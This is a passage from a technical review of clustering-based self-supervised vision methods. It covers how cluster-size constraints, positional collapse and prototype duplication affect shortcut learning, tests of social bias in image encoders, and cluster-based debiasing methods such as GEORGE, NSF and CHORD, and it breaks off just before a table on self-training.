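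The power law helped when the classes were unequal in size. The researchers pretrained on iNaturalist 2018, which has 8,142 species, some photographed far more often than others. Species recognition accuracy was 29.1% with equal-sized clusters, 30.1% with the power law, and 32.1% when $\pi$ matched the true species frequencies, which a user would not normally know.

Using the power law on ImageNet, whose classes are roughly equal in size, greatly reduced accuracy. It fell from 81.7% to 63.8% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and from 41.9% to 22.0% on the iNaturalist species. A wrong guess about the distribution can therefore lower accuracy by far more than a reasonable guess raises it.

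Assran and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembled a test with a planted shortcut. They put a handwritten digit in the top left corner of greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The digits followed a power law with $\tau = 0.5$, so the most common appeared in about 20% of the images and the rarest in about 6%, while the ten object classes stayed equally common. When the clusters had to be equal in size, the encoder discarded the digit, and an image's nearest neighbours showed various digits. When the cluster sizes followed the digits' distribution, the nearest neighbours all had the same digit.

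The experiment supports the idea that self-labelling favours cues that fit its cluster sizes. If the digit is an unwanted feature, equal clusters reduce the encoder's reliance on it, but in the illustration with 90 waterbirds they suppress the class. However, the experiment provides example images rather than accuracy figures, and the digit was not a proxy for an object class, so it does not measure errors on conflicting examples.

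### Clusters that encode position

Clusters of equal size can also form around a cue unrelated to image content. Darcet and colleagues found this while developing CAPI, which applies self-labelling to patches. A teacher network receives the whole image and assigns each of the image's 196 patches to clusters. A student network receives about a third of the patches and predicts the clusters of some of the missing ones.

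The student needs a missing patch's position to identify which patch to predict. If the clusters encode position, the student can predict the correct cluster from position alone. Darcet and colleagues saw position begin to outweigh content in the teacher's representations, a failure they call positional collapse. In the extreme case, the loss falls to zero without the student using the image. More often, the clusters mixed position with content.

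Balancing the clusters over all patches does not prevent this, because every position is equally common. Suppose there are two clusters, with 100 patches from the top of an image and 100 from the bottom. The clusters would be balanced even if one contained all the top patches and the other all the bottom ones. Darcet and colleagues therefore run Sinkhorn-Knopp separately at each position. Each cluster must then contain 50 patches from the top and 50 from the bottom, so a patch's position no longer helps predict its cluster.

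They saw no positional collapse after this change, which mainly made training more stable. The score for labelling regions of ADE20K, a set of annotated scenes, rose only from 28.5 to 29.1, and ImageNet accuracy rose only from 81.3% to 81.4%. The comparison does not measure how much information about position stayed in the encoder.

In principle, the repair can also distort clusters for content that is tied to position. Sky usually appears near the top of a photograph, but a cluster for sky would have to take equally many patches from the bottom. For the same reason, the repair would not work for the background in the example with 45, 5, 5 and 45 birds. Balancing the clusters separately on water and on land would require 25 photographs from each background in each cluster, which rules out clusters that follow species as well as those that follow background. This balancing suits a cue that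 is nearly independent of the content, as position is for many objects.

### Removing position after training

In *Franca*, Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025) used DINOv2's frozen representations to group patches from ordinary photographs into about 65,000 clusters. Many clusters contained patches from the same part of the frame, which suggests that location influenced the grouping more than content did.

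Their correction, RASA, works on an encoder that has finished training. It repeats three steps:

1. Train a linear layer to predict each patch's row and column from its representation $z$.
2. Turn the layer's two sets of weights into perpendicular directions of length one, $u_r$ and $u_c$.
3. Subtract the part of the representation that lies along these directions:

$$z \leftarrow z - (z \cdot u_r)\,u_r - (z \cdot u_c)\,u_c$$

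The linear layer stops improving after about eight rounds. The subtractions combine into a single matrix that can be merged into the encoder's last layer, so the corrected encoder takes no longer to run. Like Stojnić and colleagues' correction for compression settings, RASA targets only what a linear layer can detect.

RASA made the clusters less dependent on location. Its effect on accuracy is harder to isolate because the main comparison combines it with further training at high resolution. In a DINOv2 model that the researchers retrained, RASA and the high-resolution training together raised a score for labelling regions from 30.0 to 32.4, while nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet fell from 77.0% to 76.8%. In the matching version of Franca, the region-labelling score rose from 31.6 to 35.0 and ImageNet accuracy from 77.5% to 79.6%. Venkataramanan and colleagues also report initial signs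 that DINOv3 still has a positional bias.

### Several clusterings at once

Removing colour or position requires knowing which cue is unwanted. An encoder can instead learn from several clusterings, so that no single cue determines all the labels. Asano and colleagues point out that the same objects can reasonably be grouped by colour, size, type or viewpoint. SeLa can therefore give one encoder several heads, each with its own set of labels, and minimise the sum of their losses.

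Using ten heads instead of one raised ImageNet accuracy from 44.7% to 46.7% for AlexNet and from 51.8% to 61.5% for ResNet-50. In the bird example, one head might follow the background and another the species, and the encoder would then have to represent both. However, the summed loss does not reward the heads for differing, so all of them could follow the background.

Franca uses five nested clusterings of images and patches, each with its own head. One head takes the whole representation as input. The others take only its first half, quarter, eighth or sixteenth and use proportionally fewer clusters. The heads therefore group images more or less finely, but they may still rely on the same cue. When Venkataramanan and colleagues trained Franca and DINOv2 on the same images, before any correction for position, Franca scored 82.0% on ImageNet and DINOv2 81.2%. Franca also hides patches differently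 during training, so the nested clusterings may not account for the whole gain.

A head fitted on biased data can rely on the shortcut even if the encoder represents both cues, as in the experiments of Shi and colleagues.

### Duplicate prototypes

The equal-size constraint is often weaker than it looks, because some clusters can be duplicates of others. Govindarajan and colleagues found that many prototypes in the DINO family become almost identical during training, which they call partial prototype collapse. In *Why Prototypes Collapse* (2025), Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues found the same problem in other methods. They count two prototypes as duplicates if the angle between them is less than about 13 degrees.

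| Encoder | Prototypes at the start | Distinct prototypes after training |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 60,000 | 908 |
| CARP | 65,536 | 7,052 |
| DINOv2, whole images | 131,072 | 2,556 |
| DINOv2, patches | 131,072 | 110,201 |
| CAPI | 16,384 | 16,383 |

CARP is a related method that compares images with random subsets of the prototypes.

Duplicate prototypes let a model satisfy the constraint even when its distinct clusters are unequal in size. In the example with 90 waterbirds and 10 landbirds, nine of ten prototypes could be identical and share the waterbirds equally. Each prototype would have ten images, but there would be only two distinct clusters, one of waterbirds and one of landbirds. Consistent with this, Govindarajan and colleagues found that prototypes with more duplicates tended to account for a larger share of the images.

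Reducing duplicate prototypes appears to help even when classes are unequal. Govindarajan and colleagues added a penalty that pushes prototypes apart, and in tests by Arteaga and colleagues it raised DINO's accuracy on iNaturalist from 45.3% to 49.0%, with gains for both rare and common species. Having more distinct clusters probably helps an encoder separate similar species, and this seems to outweigh any benefit from unequal cluster sizes.

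Arteaga and colleagues attribute the duplicate prototypes to training the encoder and the prototypes on the same loss. Moving prototypes together makes the prediction task easier without improving the encoder. CAPI, which learns its teacher's prototypes with a separate loss, lost only one prototype. They therefore tried training the encoder and the prototypes completely separately, by fitting the prototypes to the representations as a mixture of Gaussians.

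This eliminated the duplicates, but the encoders did not always improve. On iNaturalist, CARP's accuracy rose from 45.9% to 48.9%, while DINO's fell from 45.3% to 36.2%. Arteaga and colleagues attribute the drop to DINO's sensitivity to its training settings. They describe prototype collapse as a kind of shortcut learning, but say they do not mean reliance on spurious correlations. More varied prototypes could capture more backgrounds just as well as more species.

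### Tests with planted shortcuts

No controlled experiment appears to have tested SeLa or SwAV on images with a planted shortcut, so the claim that their clusters can amplify a bias rests on the argument above and on related experiments.

DINO is a partial exception. When Zhu and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with planted corruption, it was more accurate than SimCLR, which is some evidence that its form of clustering does not make it especially vulnerable to shortcuts. But the heads were also trained on biased images, the comparison included no supervised encoder, and the researchers did not examine which cue DINO's clusters followed.

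Other tests used encoders trained on ordinary photographs. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) reports that DINO correctly classified 80.0% of waterbirds on land and DINOv2 96.7%, compared with 73.3% for DeiT, a supervised vision transformer. Removing selected components from the DINO encoder raised its accuracy to 91.1%. DINO was also among the self-supervised encoders that performed nearly as well as supervised ones in the Waterbirds tests of Izmailov and colleagues. None of these encoders learned its clusters from the biased images, so the results provide little evidence about whether clustering amplifies a bias.

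The closest evidence for SwAV concerns ImageNet's natural backgrounds. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) removed or swapped backgrounds in some training views, which made SwAV and two other self-supervised methods, MoCo v2 and BYOL, depend less on the background. Removing backgrounds also raised SwAV's accuracy by 1.5 to 2.1 points on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of test photographs. This supports the claim that augmentations influence which cue SwAV uses. But the study did not plant a shortcut, so it cannot show how the strength of a correlation affects the clusters. Studies of social associations in clustering-based models also measure biases that the training images already contain.

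Hamidieh and colleagues tested two other self-supervised methods, SimSiam and SimCLR, on data with planted shortcuts, and *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (2022) tested SimCLR on coloured digits. In the latter study, training the linear head on data in which colour matched the class 99.5% of the time led to many more errors on digits whose colour conflicted with their class, even when the encoder had been trained on unbiased digits. A test of SeLa would therefore need to train the linear head on balanced data and include a supervised encoder trained on the same biased images as SeLa.

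Such a test could also independently vary how common each class and each background is. If the argument about cluster sizes is right, SeLa with few clusters should rely more on the background when only the backgrounds are equally common, and more on the class when only the classes are. Comparing the clusters with the class and background labels after each update would show whether an early bias toward the background grows during training. Clusters that follow the background would be a fault in the encoder's training, although they could help someone find unlabelled groups.

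## Social associations in contrastive and clustering-based models

One study directly compares clustering and contrastive methods, but it examines social associations rather than a planted shortcut. A social association is a link in the representation between a group of people and something else, such as men and careers. If a dataset shows men in offices more often than it shows women in offices, an encoder trained on it may give pictures of men and pictures of offices similar representations, even without labels for either.

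*A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* (Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo, 2022) counted social associations in eleven self-supervised models. Contrastive models had more of them than clustering-based models, but it is unclear how much of the difference is social and how much is due to the choice of clustering.

### An association test for images

The test comes from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures into paired categories, and faster sorting is taken as a sign of a stronger association. Steed and Caliskan (2020), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, replaced reaction times with similarities between representations. Their Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT) needs two sets of target pictures, $X$ and $Y$, such as men and women, and two sets of attribute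 pictures, $A$ and $B$, such as careers and family life. Each target picture $w$ gets a score:

$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w, a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w, b)$$

The cosine is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a picture of a man has an average similarity of 0.50 to the career pictures and 0.40 to the family pictures, its score is 0.10. The test statistic is the total score of the men minus that of the women:

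$$S = \sum_{x \in X} s(x) - \sum_{y \in Y} s(y)$$

A permutation test estimates how easily chance could produce this result. It pools the pictures of men and women, splits them into two equal sets in many different ways, and recalculates $S$ each time. The p-value is the share of splits that give a value at least as large as the real one. The strength of the association is the effect size:

$$d = \frac{\bar s_X - \bar s_Y}{\sigma}$$

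Here $\bar s_X$ and $\bar s_Y$ are the average scores of the men and the women, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all their scores. With equal numbers of men and women, $d$ cannot exceed 2.

Steed and Caliskan tested SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR, and iGPT, which learns by predicting the next pixel. Both had trained on ImageNet without labels, and both associated men with careers and women with family ($d$ = 0.74 for SimCLRv2 and 0.62 for iGPT). At least one model showed a significant association in 8 of the 15 tests copied from psychology. When the researchers randomly shuffled the pictures from one test, only 1.2% of 1,000 trials gave a p-value below 0.01, so the test rarely finds an association in arbitrary sets of pictures. This check cannot show which property of the pictures causes an association.

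### Results for eleven models

Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 tests on each network. Every network was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, except for one untrained ResNet-50. The table shows how many associations in the final layer had a p-value below 0.01.

| Model | Type of training | Passes through the data | ImageNet accuracy | Associations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Geometric | 70 | 55.0% | 0 |
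| Jigsaw | Geometric | 105 | 48.6% | 5 |
| Relative location | Geometric | 70 | 49.3% | 12 |
| ODC | Clustering | 440 | 57.7% | 2 |
| ClusterFit | Clustering | 105 | 53.6% | 6 |
| SwAV | Clustering and contrastive | 200 | 73.9% | 6 |
| SimCLR | Contrastive | 200 | 66.6% | 9 |
| MoCo v2 | Contrastive | 200 | 67.7% | 10 |
| BYOL | Contrastive | 200 | 71.6% | 10 |
| NPID | Contrastive | 200 | 56.6% | 11 |
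| MoCo v1 | Contrastive | 200 | 61.0% | 12 |
| Supervised | Human labels | 90 | 74.1% | 8 |
| Random weights | None | – | – | 10 |

The counts come from the paper's chart. Its text gives a slightly wider range of 8 to 12 for the contrastive models. The geometric tasks are rotation prediction, reordering shuffled tiles (jigsaw), and Doersch and colleagues' patch task (relative location). ODC is a form of DeepCluster that updates its labels continuously, and ClusterFit trains on clusters taken from another network. NPID treats every image as its own class. Sirotkin and colleagues count BYOL as contrastive although it uses no negatives.

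Sirotkin and colleagues compared the five contrastive models with a second group of five, made up of the three geometric models plus ODC and ClusterFit. They left out SwAV because it is a hybrid. They then reassigned the ten models to two groups of five and checked how often this produced a larger gap than the original grouping. Averaged over significance thresholds from 0 to 0.1, the probability of a larger gap was 0.049 (0.045 in the preprint). At the 0.01 threshold alone, the counts in the table imply that 4 of the 252 possible splits, or 1.6%, give a larger gap.

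This is modest evidence about contrastive training and weaker evidence about clustering, since only two of the five models in the second group use clusters. The calculation also treats the models as unrelated, although MoCo v2 is a revision of MoCo v1 that borrows from SimCLR.

Sirotkin and colleagues suggest that a contrastive loss makes the representations of a person and an attribute more similar when their pictures look alike, and that a geometric task does this less. They did not test the idea, and it does not explain why relative location, a geometric task, had as many associations as any contrastive model. It also does not clearly predict fewer associations in clustering models, because clustering trains the network to give different images the same label, which should bring similar-looking pictures together more directly than matching two views of one image does.

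### Brightness, colour and the choice of tests

The untrained network showed ten associations, more than the supervised one. Sirotkin and colleagues suspected that the test pictures were responsible. They scrambled the pixels of the target pictures, which destroys every object but keeps the overall brightness and colour, and reran 13 tests in which the untrained network had shown an association. Eleven of the 13 associations remained. Pictures chosen to represent pleasantness tend to be bright, as do pictures of people with light skin, so a network that responds to brightness will link the two.

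The study's supplement, Sirotkin (2022), lists the result of every test. The two associations that disappeared after scrambling both concerned gender and careers, so brightness and colour are less likely to explain them. Seven of the 39 tests concern gender and careers. On these, the contrastive models had between two and six associations with a listed p-value below 0.01, and ODC, ClusterFit and SwAV had between one and four. The ranges overlap, so the gap between the two families of models is less clear on these tests.

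Even these tests may measure something simpler than a concept of careers. The untrained network had two such associations before scrambling, perhaps because of outlines or textures. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, 2023) found gender cues throughout two popular image datasets, including in people's outlines.

The number of associations is also a crude measure in other ways:

- Twenty of the 39 tests combine race and gender and reuse many of the same pictures, so one peculiarity of those pictures can add several associations to a model's count.
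- One test is a harmless control that links flowers with pleasantness and insects with unpleasantness. It accounts for one of ODC's two associations. The other links men with careers and women with family.
- The disability test has only four pictures in each target group, which allows 70 splits, so its p-value cannot fall below 1/70, or 1.4%. The rotation network had the lowest possible value on this test and still counts as having no associations.
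- The test looks in only one direction. ODC had four strong associations opposite to the expected ones, such as linking old people rather than young people with pleasantness ($d$ = −1.37).

Counting the opposite associations as well raises the totals to roughly 12 to 16 for the contrastive models and 6 to 9 for ODC, ClusterFit and SwAV, so the difference between the families is not just a result of testing in one direction.

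### Differences in training and accuracy

ODC trained for more than twice as long as any contrastive model, while ClusterFit trained for about half as long as the contrastive models. *MODEL ZOO*, a list of released networks, includes a ClusterFit model with the same accuracy and training length as the one Sirotkin and colleagues tested. Its training labels were 16,000 clusters that came from a rotation-prediction network. If Sirotkin and colleagues used this model, its associations depend partly on what the rotation-prediction network had learned.

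SwAV, which the group test excluded, is a better comparison with BYOL because the two trained for the same number of passes, with the same batch size and learning rate, and reached similar accuracy. SwAV had six associations (at most five according to the supplement), compared with BYOL's ten. This favours clustering, but there is only one network of each kind, and SwAV also matches two views of each image. SwAV was the most accurate of the self-supervised models, so high accuracy does not require many associations.

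An association in the representation matters mainly if it leads to mistakes, so Sirotkin and colleagues trained linear heads on SimCLR and ODC to label people in photographs as friends, family, a couple or professional colleagues. SimCLR was more accurate than ODC on photographs of male professionals (82.5% against 74.6%) but less accurate on photographs of female professionals (72.7% against 81.8%). They conclude that SimCLR's stronger link between men and careers carried over to the task. But the percentages for women match eight and nine correct answers out of 11, so the two models may differ by only one photograph.

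### Opposite associations from the same training images

Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt (2023), in *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers*, applied the 15 basic tests to six vision transformers. Three of them (DINO, MSN and a version of MoCo) match views of an image, and the other three (MAE, BEiT and iGPT) predict missing parts of an image. The models that match views had fewer significant associations on average.

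DINO and MSN assign images to clusters, while MoCo is contrastive, so these results also help compare the two families. MoCo linked men with careers much more strongly ($d$ = 1.41) than DINO (0.38) or MSN (0.14) did, which fits the earlier pattern, but the pattern does not hold across the other tests. Excluding the flower and insect control, the mean absolute effect size was 0.56 for MoCo, 0.64 for DINO and 0.65 for MSN. The models also differ in training data as well as method, since MoCo was trained on the 1,000-class version of ImageNet and the others on the larger ImageNet-21k.

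Models trained on the same images sometimes had opposite associations. BEiT associated pleasantness with lighter skin ($d$ = 1.14), and MSN associated it with darker skin ($d$ = −1.09). In a test comparing European and Native Americans, the effect was 0.84 for DINO and −1.15 for MAE. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that the training task affects the direction of an association as well as its strength. But the test sets are small. The skin-tone test in Steed and Caliskan's version has seven pictures of each group, and with so few pictures, chance alone typically produces effects of about 0.5.

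All six models linked women with family more than with careers and linked Arab-Muslims with unpleasantness, which suggests that the training images contain these patterns.

Brinkmann and colleagues also used an image generator to turn men into women and women into men in ImageNet photographs, keeping the surroundings, and added 159,393 of the results to the training set. This reduced the gender–career effect from 1.25 to 1.04 for MoCo but raised it from 0.50 to 0.55 for MAE. The rise for MAE suggests that the link between gender and surroundings is not the only cause of the effect, although the new images enlarged the dataset by only about an eighth, so most of the original link remained. MAE's accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell from 82.9% to 71.2%, so the added images may have harmed its training more generally.

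### SwAV trained on a billion photographs

A clustering-based model can also look fairer because of its training images. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, used SwAV to train the SEER models on a billion randomly chosen public Instagram photographs. They report that these models are fairer and less biased than supervised models or models trained on ImageNet.

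One of their tests takes a photograph of a face, finds the most similar face in a second collection, and checks whether both have the same gender label. The first three models in the table have the same architecture.

| Training | Images | Correct for women | Correct for men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | ImageNet | 67.5% | 91.8% | 24.3 |
| SwAV | ImageNet | 62.1% | 93.0% | 30.9 |
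| SwAV (SEER) | Instagram | 86.7% | 96.1% | 9.4 |
| SwAV (SEER), 10 billion parameters | Instagram | 93.9% | 95.8% | 1.9 |

SwAV had a larger gap than supervised training when both used the same architecture and images. The gap narrowed only when the training images changed, and it narrowed further with a larger model. Instagram photographs show many more people than ImageNet's do, and there were nearly 800 times as many of them, so the narrowing could be due to the kind of image, the number of images, or both. Training SwAV on about a million Instagram photographs would help to separate these effects. Brinkmann and colleagues found that social associations were weaker on average in larger versions of MAE and iGPT, so model size may matter for these associations too.

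A small gap on this test means that the encoder represents gender about equally well for women and men. The representation may still contain information about gender, which a head trained on skewed data could use as a shortcut.

In another test, the training method seems to matter more. Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned each model on labelled images and counted how often it gave a face a non-human label, such as an animal. The supervised model mislabelled 1.8% to 6.0% of faces this way, depending on gender and skin tone. SwAV trained on ImageNet mislabelled at most 0.3%, so the improvement did not require the Instagram photographs. The largest SEER model did about as well, but it labelled roughly 90% of women and fewer than 60% of men as "face" or "people".

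SEER also recognised household objects more accurately than the supervised model with the same architecture. Accuracy rose from 48.3% to 59.5% for low-income households and from 77.9% to 86.0% for high-income ones, so the gap between them narrowed only from 29.6 to 26.5 percentage points. The test did not include SwAV trained on ImageNet, so it does not show how much of the gain came from training without labels and how much from photographs taken in more countries.

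## Clusters and pseudo-labels used to find and reduce bias

Clusters that follow the background can reveal groups that nobody has labelled. If a biased bird classifier represents waterbirds on land differently from waterbirds on water, clustering its representations can separate the two without background labels. Group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group, can then use the clusters as its groups. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) gives some support for this idea, reporting that K-means clusters of a standard hair-colour classifier's representations on CelebA tended to follow other attributes of the faces.

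### Clusters as groups

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, introduced a method called GEORGE:

1. Train a network on the class labels in the standard way.
2. Compress its representations to fewer numbers and cluster each class separately.
3. Train a new network with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.
4. Keep the version of the new network that does best on its worst validation cluster.

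If two groups within a class had identical distributions of representations, the classification head would misclassify the same share of each. A gap in accuracy therefore means that their representations differ, though they may still overlap heavily. Ordinary K-means missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, so GEORGE divides the images into more clusters than seem necessary and then discards the extra ones that look unreliable.

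GEORGE's clusters caught most of the rare images but mixed them with many others. In every run on Waterbirds, one cluster held at least 91% of the waterbirds on land, but these birds made up as little as 19% of the cluster. On CelebA, one cluster held at least 88% of the blond men, who made up as little as 14% of the cluster. Because GEORGE clusters each class separately, the other members were blond women, and giving the cluster more weight mostly helped women. AFR, which reweights images by the network's mistakes, had the same difficulty on CelebA.

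Representations from BiT, a separate pretrained encoder, gave better clusters on CelebA, with blond men making up at least 93% of their cluster. This raised GEORGE's worst-group accuracy from 53.7% to 87.3%, close to the 89.3% that group DRO reached with true group labels. On the other three datasets, however, the biased network's own representations worked better than BiT's, and GEORGE has no automatic way to choose between them.

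Clusters can also reveal bias before anyone tries to correct it. On Waterbirds, the standard network averaged 97.3% accuracy but scored 76.8% on its worst cluster. The clusters understated the problem, since accuracy on the true worst group was 63.3%.

In a collection of skin photographs, 48% of the benign images showed a coloured patch, and the clusters separated these from the rest. In 70% of runs, the clusters also separated out benign lesions that had needed a biopsy. The network's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 for this second group. Neither GEORGE nor group DRO with true labels raised the AUC for this group, probably because these lesions are hard to diagnose rather than rare.

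### Weighting clusters by size and loss

Seo, Lee and Han (2021), in *Unsupervised Learning of Debiased Representations with Pseudo-Attributes*, also cluster each class in the representation of a standard network. They call the cluster numbers pseudo-attributes, because they stand in for unknown attributes such as gender. Instead of using group DRO, they train a new network in which every image in cluster $k$ has the weight

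$$\omega_k = \frac{\bar\ell_k}{N_k}$$

Here $\bar\ell_k$ is the new network's average loss on cluster $k$, which the method updates during training, and $N_k$ is the number of images in the cluster. If one cluster has 4,000 images with an average loss of 0.05, and another has 200 with an average loss of 0.5, an image in the small cluster gets 200 times the weight of one in the large cluster, and the small cluster gets ten times the total weight.

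Using cluster size to set the weights raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA more than using loss did. Accuracy was 41.0% with standard training, 57.4% with loss alone, 76.6% with size alone, and 82.5% with both. Some of the gain from size may come from balancing the classes. If each class has the same number of clusters, giving every cluster equal total weight also gives blond and dark-haired people equal total weight.

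The method also raised average worst-group accuracy across 22 CelebA attributes that correlated with gender, from 39.9% to 69.8%, about the same as group DRO with true group labels. It assumes that conflicting examples form small clusters with a high loss. A cluster of blurred or mislabelled images can also be small and have a high loss, and a rare group scattered across several large clusters would get little extra weight.

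### Describing the bias in words

Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2024), in *Learning Robust Classifiers with Self-Guided Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, cluster images by the cues a network seems to rely on. A captioning model first describes every training image, and the method collects the nouns and adjectives as possible attributes. It then scores each attribute $a$ for each class $c$:

$$\gamma(a,c) = \tanh\left|\log \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(c \text{ with } a)}{\mathrm{Acc}(c \text{ without } a)}\right|$$

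If the network recognises 60% of waterbirds whose captions mention a forest and 95% of other waterbirds, "forest" scores 0.43 for waterbirds. On the Waterbirds dataset, the highest-scoring words included "pool", "boat" and "beach" for landbirds, and "forest" and "tree" for waterbirds.

The method represents each image as a list of its attribute scores, and K-means divides these lists into three clusters. The network then gets a new head that predicts the class and cluster together, so two classes become six labels. Training samples equally from the clusters within each class, and draws more images from classes whose clusters are more uneven in size. Because the network may learn a different shortcut, the method recalculates the scores and relabels the images repeatedly during training. Sampling the clusters equally contributed the most to the method's accuracy.

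The approach depends on captions that mention the shortcut. A caption is unlikely to mention JPEG compression, for example. Zheng and colleagues rely on ordinary augmentation for cues such as size and orientation. The scores also come from accuracy on the training images, so every attribute would score zero if the network classified all of those images correctly.

Descriptions can also help people inspect a collection. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to propose ways of grouping images and to name the groups. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues applied this method to images generated by DALL·E 3, they found that the chief executives in its portraits tended to have short, dark hair.

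### Images closer to the wrong class

*Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler test for conflicting examples. Its method, NSF, computes the average representation of each class and flags any image whose representation is closer to another class's average than to its own class's.

They prove that this works in a model with one core and one spurious feature. Let the core feature be $+1$ for waterbirds and $-1$ for landbirds, let the background be $+B$ for water and $-B$ for land, and let $\rho$ be the share of images in which the two agree. The waterbird centre is then at $((2\rho-1)B,\,1)$, and the landbird centre is at the opposite point. A waterbird on land, at $(-B,\,1)$, is closer to the landbird centre when

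$$4\rho^2B^2 > 4(1-\rho)^2B^2 + 4, \quad\text{or}\quad (2\rho-1)\,B^2 > 1$$

If the background agrees with the bird in 95% of images, $B$ must exceed 1.05, so the background must be slightly stronger than the bird. If it agrees in 60%, $B$ must exceed 2.24. The test therefore misses conflicting examples when the shortcut is weak, as the researchers acknowledge. The proof also treats the core feature as exact. In real photographs, a waterbird that looks like a landbird may also lie closer to the landbird centre, even when its background is water.

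After dividing each class into flagged and unflagged images, NSF averages the centres of the two groups with equal weight. In the model, the two backgrounds cancel out, leaving only the bird. NSF then learns to rescale each number in the representation so that images move towards this balanced centre, which shrinks the numbers that mostly encode the background. Finally, it fits a new head, sampling equally from the unflagged images and the flagged ones that the rescaling returned to their own class. The encoder stays frozen, so the correction takes only seconds.

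### Agreement between encoders

A single representation may mix conflicting examples with images that are merely unusual. Several of the same researchers address this with CHORD, which Li and colleagues introduced in a later paper, *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*. It uses the biased network and six other frozen encoders, including DINO, SwAV and CLIP:

1. In each encoder's representation, divide every class into images closer to their own centre and images closer to another class's.
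2. Apply each division to the biased network's representation, and learn a rescaling that brings the two parts together.
3. Keep the images that were closer to the wrong class in the biased network's representation but return to their own class after the rescaling.
4. Fit a new head, sampling these images more often when more of the encoders' divisions support them.

CHORD can also use a whitened version of the biased network's representation as an extra source of divisions, but on CelebA it did not.

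Worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 84.3% with only the biased network's own division and 89.1% when the divisions from six other encoders were added. When the researchers replaced those six with random divisions of the same size, accuracy fell to 75.3%, so the extra encoders contributed information. In a separate test with CLIP as the only extra encoder, CLIP's real division gave 85.9% and a random one gave 83.4%. Without the check in step 3, the random division gave 77.1%. The check therefore limits the damage from one bad division, but it cannot compensate for six bad ones.

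CHORD can only use images that the biased network already places closer to the wrong class, and it needs the frozen representation to contain the core feature. It does not need every encoder to separate the groups. Agreement between encoders does not prove that an image conflicts with a shortcut, because all the encoders could place a blurred bird in the wrong class.

### Clusters of image regions

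The clusters can also come from self-supervised training, without a biased classifier. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoBalT, which trains an encoder to divide each image into regions and assign each region to a cluster, called a concept. On Waterbirds, one concept seemed to correspond to water and another to trees or bamboo. Because an image can have several concepts, CoBalT can represent more than one shortcut at once.

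A separate classifier then trains on images drawn evenly from the concepts, with more weight for classes that are rare within a concept. If waterbirds and landbirds are equally common among the images with water, water no longer helps to predict the bird. As printed, the sampling formula overcorrects at its default setting. From a water concept with 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, it would draw a landbird 85% of the time.

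Arefin and colleagues report that their method, CoBalT, improves on other methods without group labels by 3% on Waterbirds and is competitive on CelebA. On UrbanCars, where both the background and an extra object are shortcuts, it did 3% better than the best method with group labels. A self-supervised encoder's clusters can therefore help reduce bias even if they follow the background, provided they are used to balance the classifier's training data rather than as labels for it to predict.

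### Worst-group results

The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after each correction, in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | 63.3 | 76.2 | 40.3 | 53.7 |
| Pseudo-attributes | 62.4 | 71.4 | 41.0 | 82.5 |
| Self-guided relabelling | 66.4 | 87.3 | 45.7 | 81.2 |
| NSF | 72.6 | 91.1 | 47.2 | 84.3 |
| CHORD | 72.6 | 93.1 | 47.2 | 89.1 |

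None of these results required group labels. The rows are not fully comparable because the pseudo-attribute study used the smaller ResNet-18, while the self-guided relabelling, NSF and CHORD results used ResNet-50.

Part of the gain may also come from the validation set. NSF and CHORD fit their corrections on validation images, and in Waterbirds each class has equal numbers of these images on land and water. Hill and colleagues found that refitting a head helps when the new data are better balanced than the old. The theorem behind NSF does not explain its success on Waterbirds, because $2\rho-1$ is zero when the backgrounds are balanced.

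GEORGE's results give some idea of how large this effect can be. It scored 76.2% when the validation images were reweighted to match the skewed training set and 83.3% without the reweighting, even though it used those images only to choose between versions of the network. CelebA is a fairer test because its validation set is about as skewed as its training set.

### Self-training on new images

Pseudo-labels can also come from self-training, in which a classifier trained on labelled images predicts labels for unlabelled ones and then trains on those predictions. This could reinforce the classifier's mistakes, but Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, prove that under certain conditions it removes a shortcut when the spurious correlation is present in the labelled images but absent from the unlabelled ones.

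They study a linear classifier that gives each image a score $t$, whose sign is the predicted class. Self-training minimises the average of

$$e^{-|t|}$$

which rewards confident predictions, right or wrong. The score is the sum of a core part and a spurious part. In the new images, the spurious part is unrelated to the class, so it acts as noise.

Suppose the core part is 3 and the background adds or subtracts 1 with equal probability. The average loss is 0.077 if the classifier uses the background and 0.050 if it ignores it, so self-training reduces the background's weight. If the core part is 0, the loss is 0.37 with the background and 1 without it, so self-training increases that weight.

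The starting classifier must therefore already make good use of the core feature. High average confidence is not enough. If the classifier gives most images very high scores but is uncertain about a few, with scores near zero, the high-scoring images have almost no effect on training, and the uncertain cases push the classifier towards the shortcut. The proof rules this out by assuming that the core feature forms well-separated groups without abrupt gaps in the scores.

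Chen and colleagues then tested neural networks on coloured digits and on CelebA. The CelebA task was to predict gender, and hair colour matched gender perfectly in the labelled images but not in the new ones. The table gives average accuracy on new images without the correlation.

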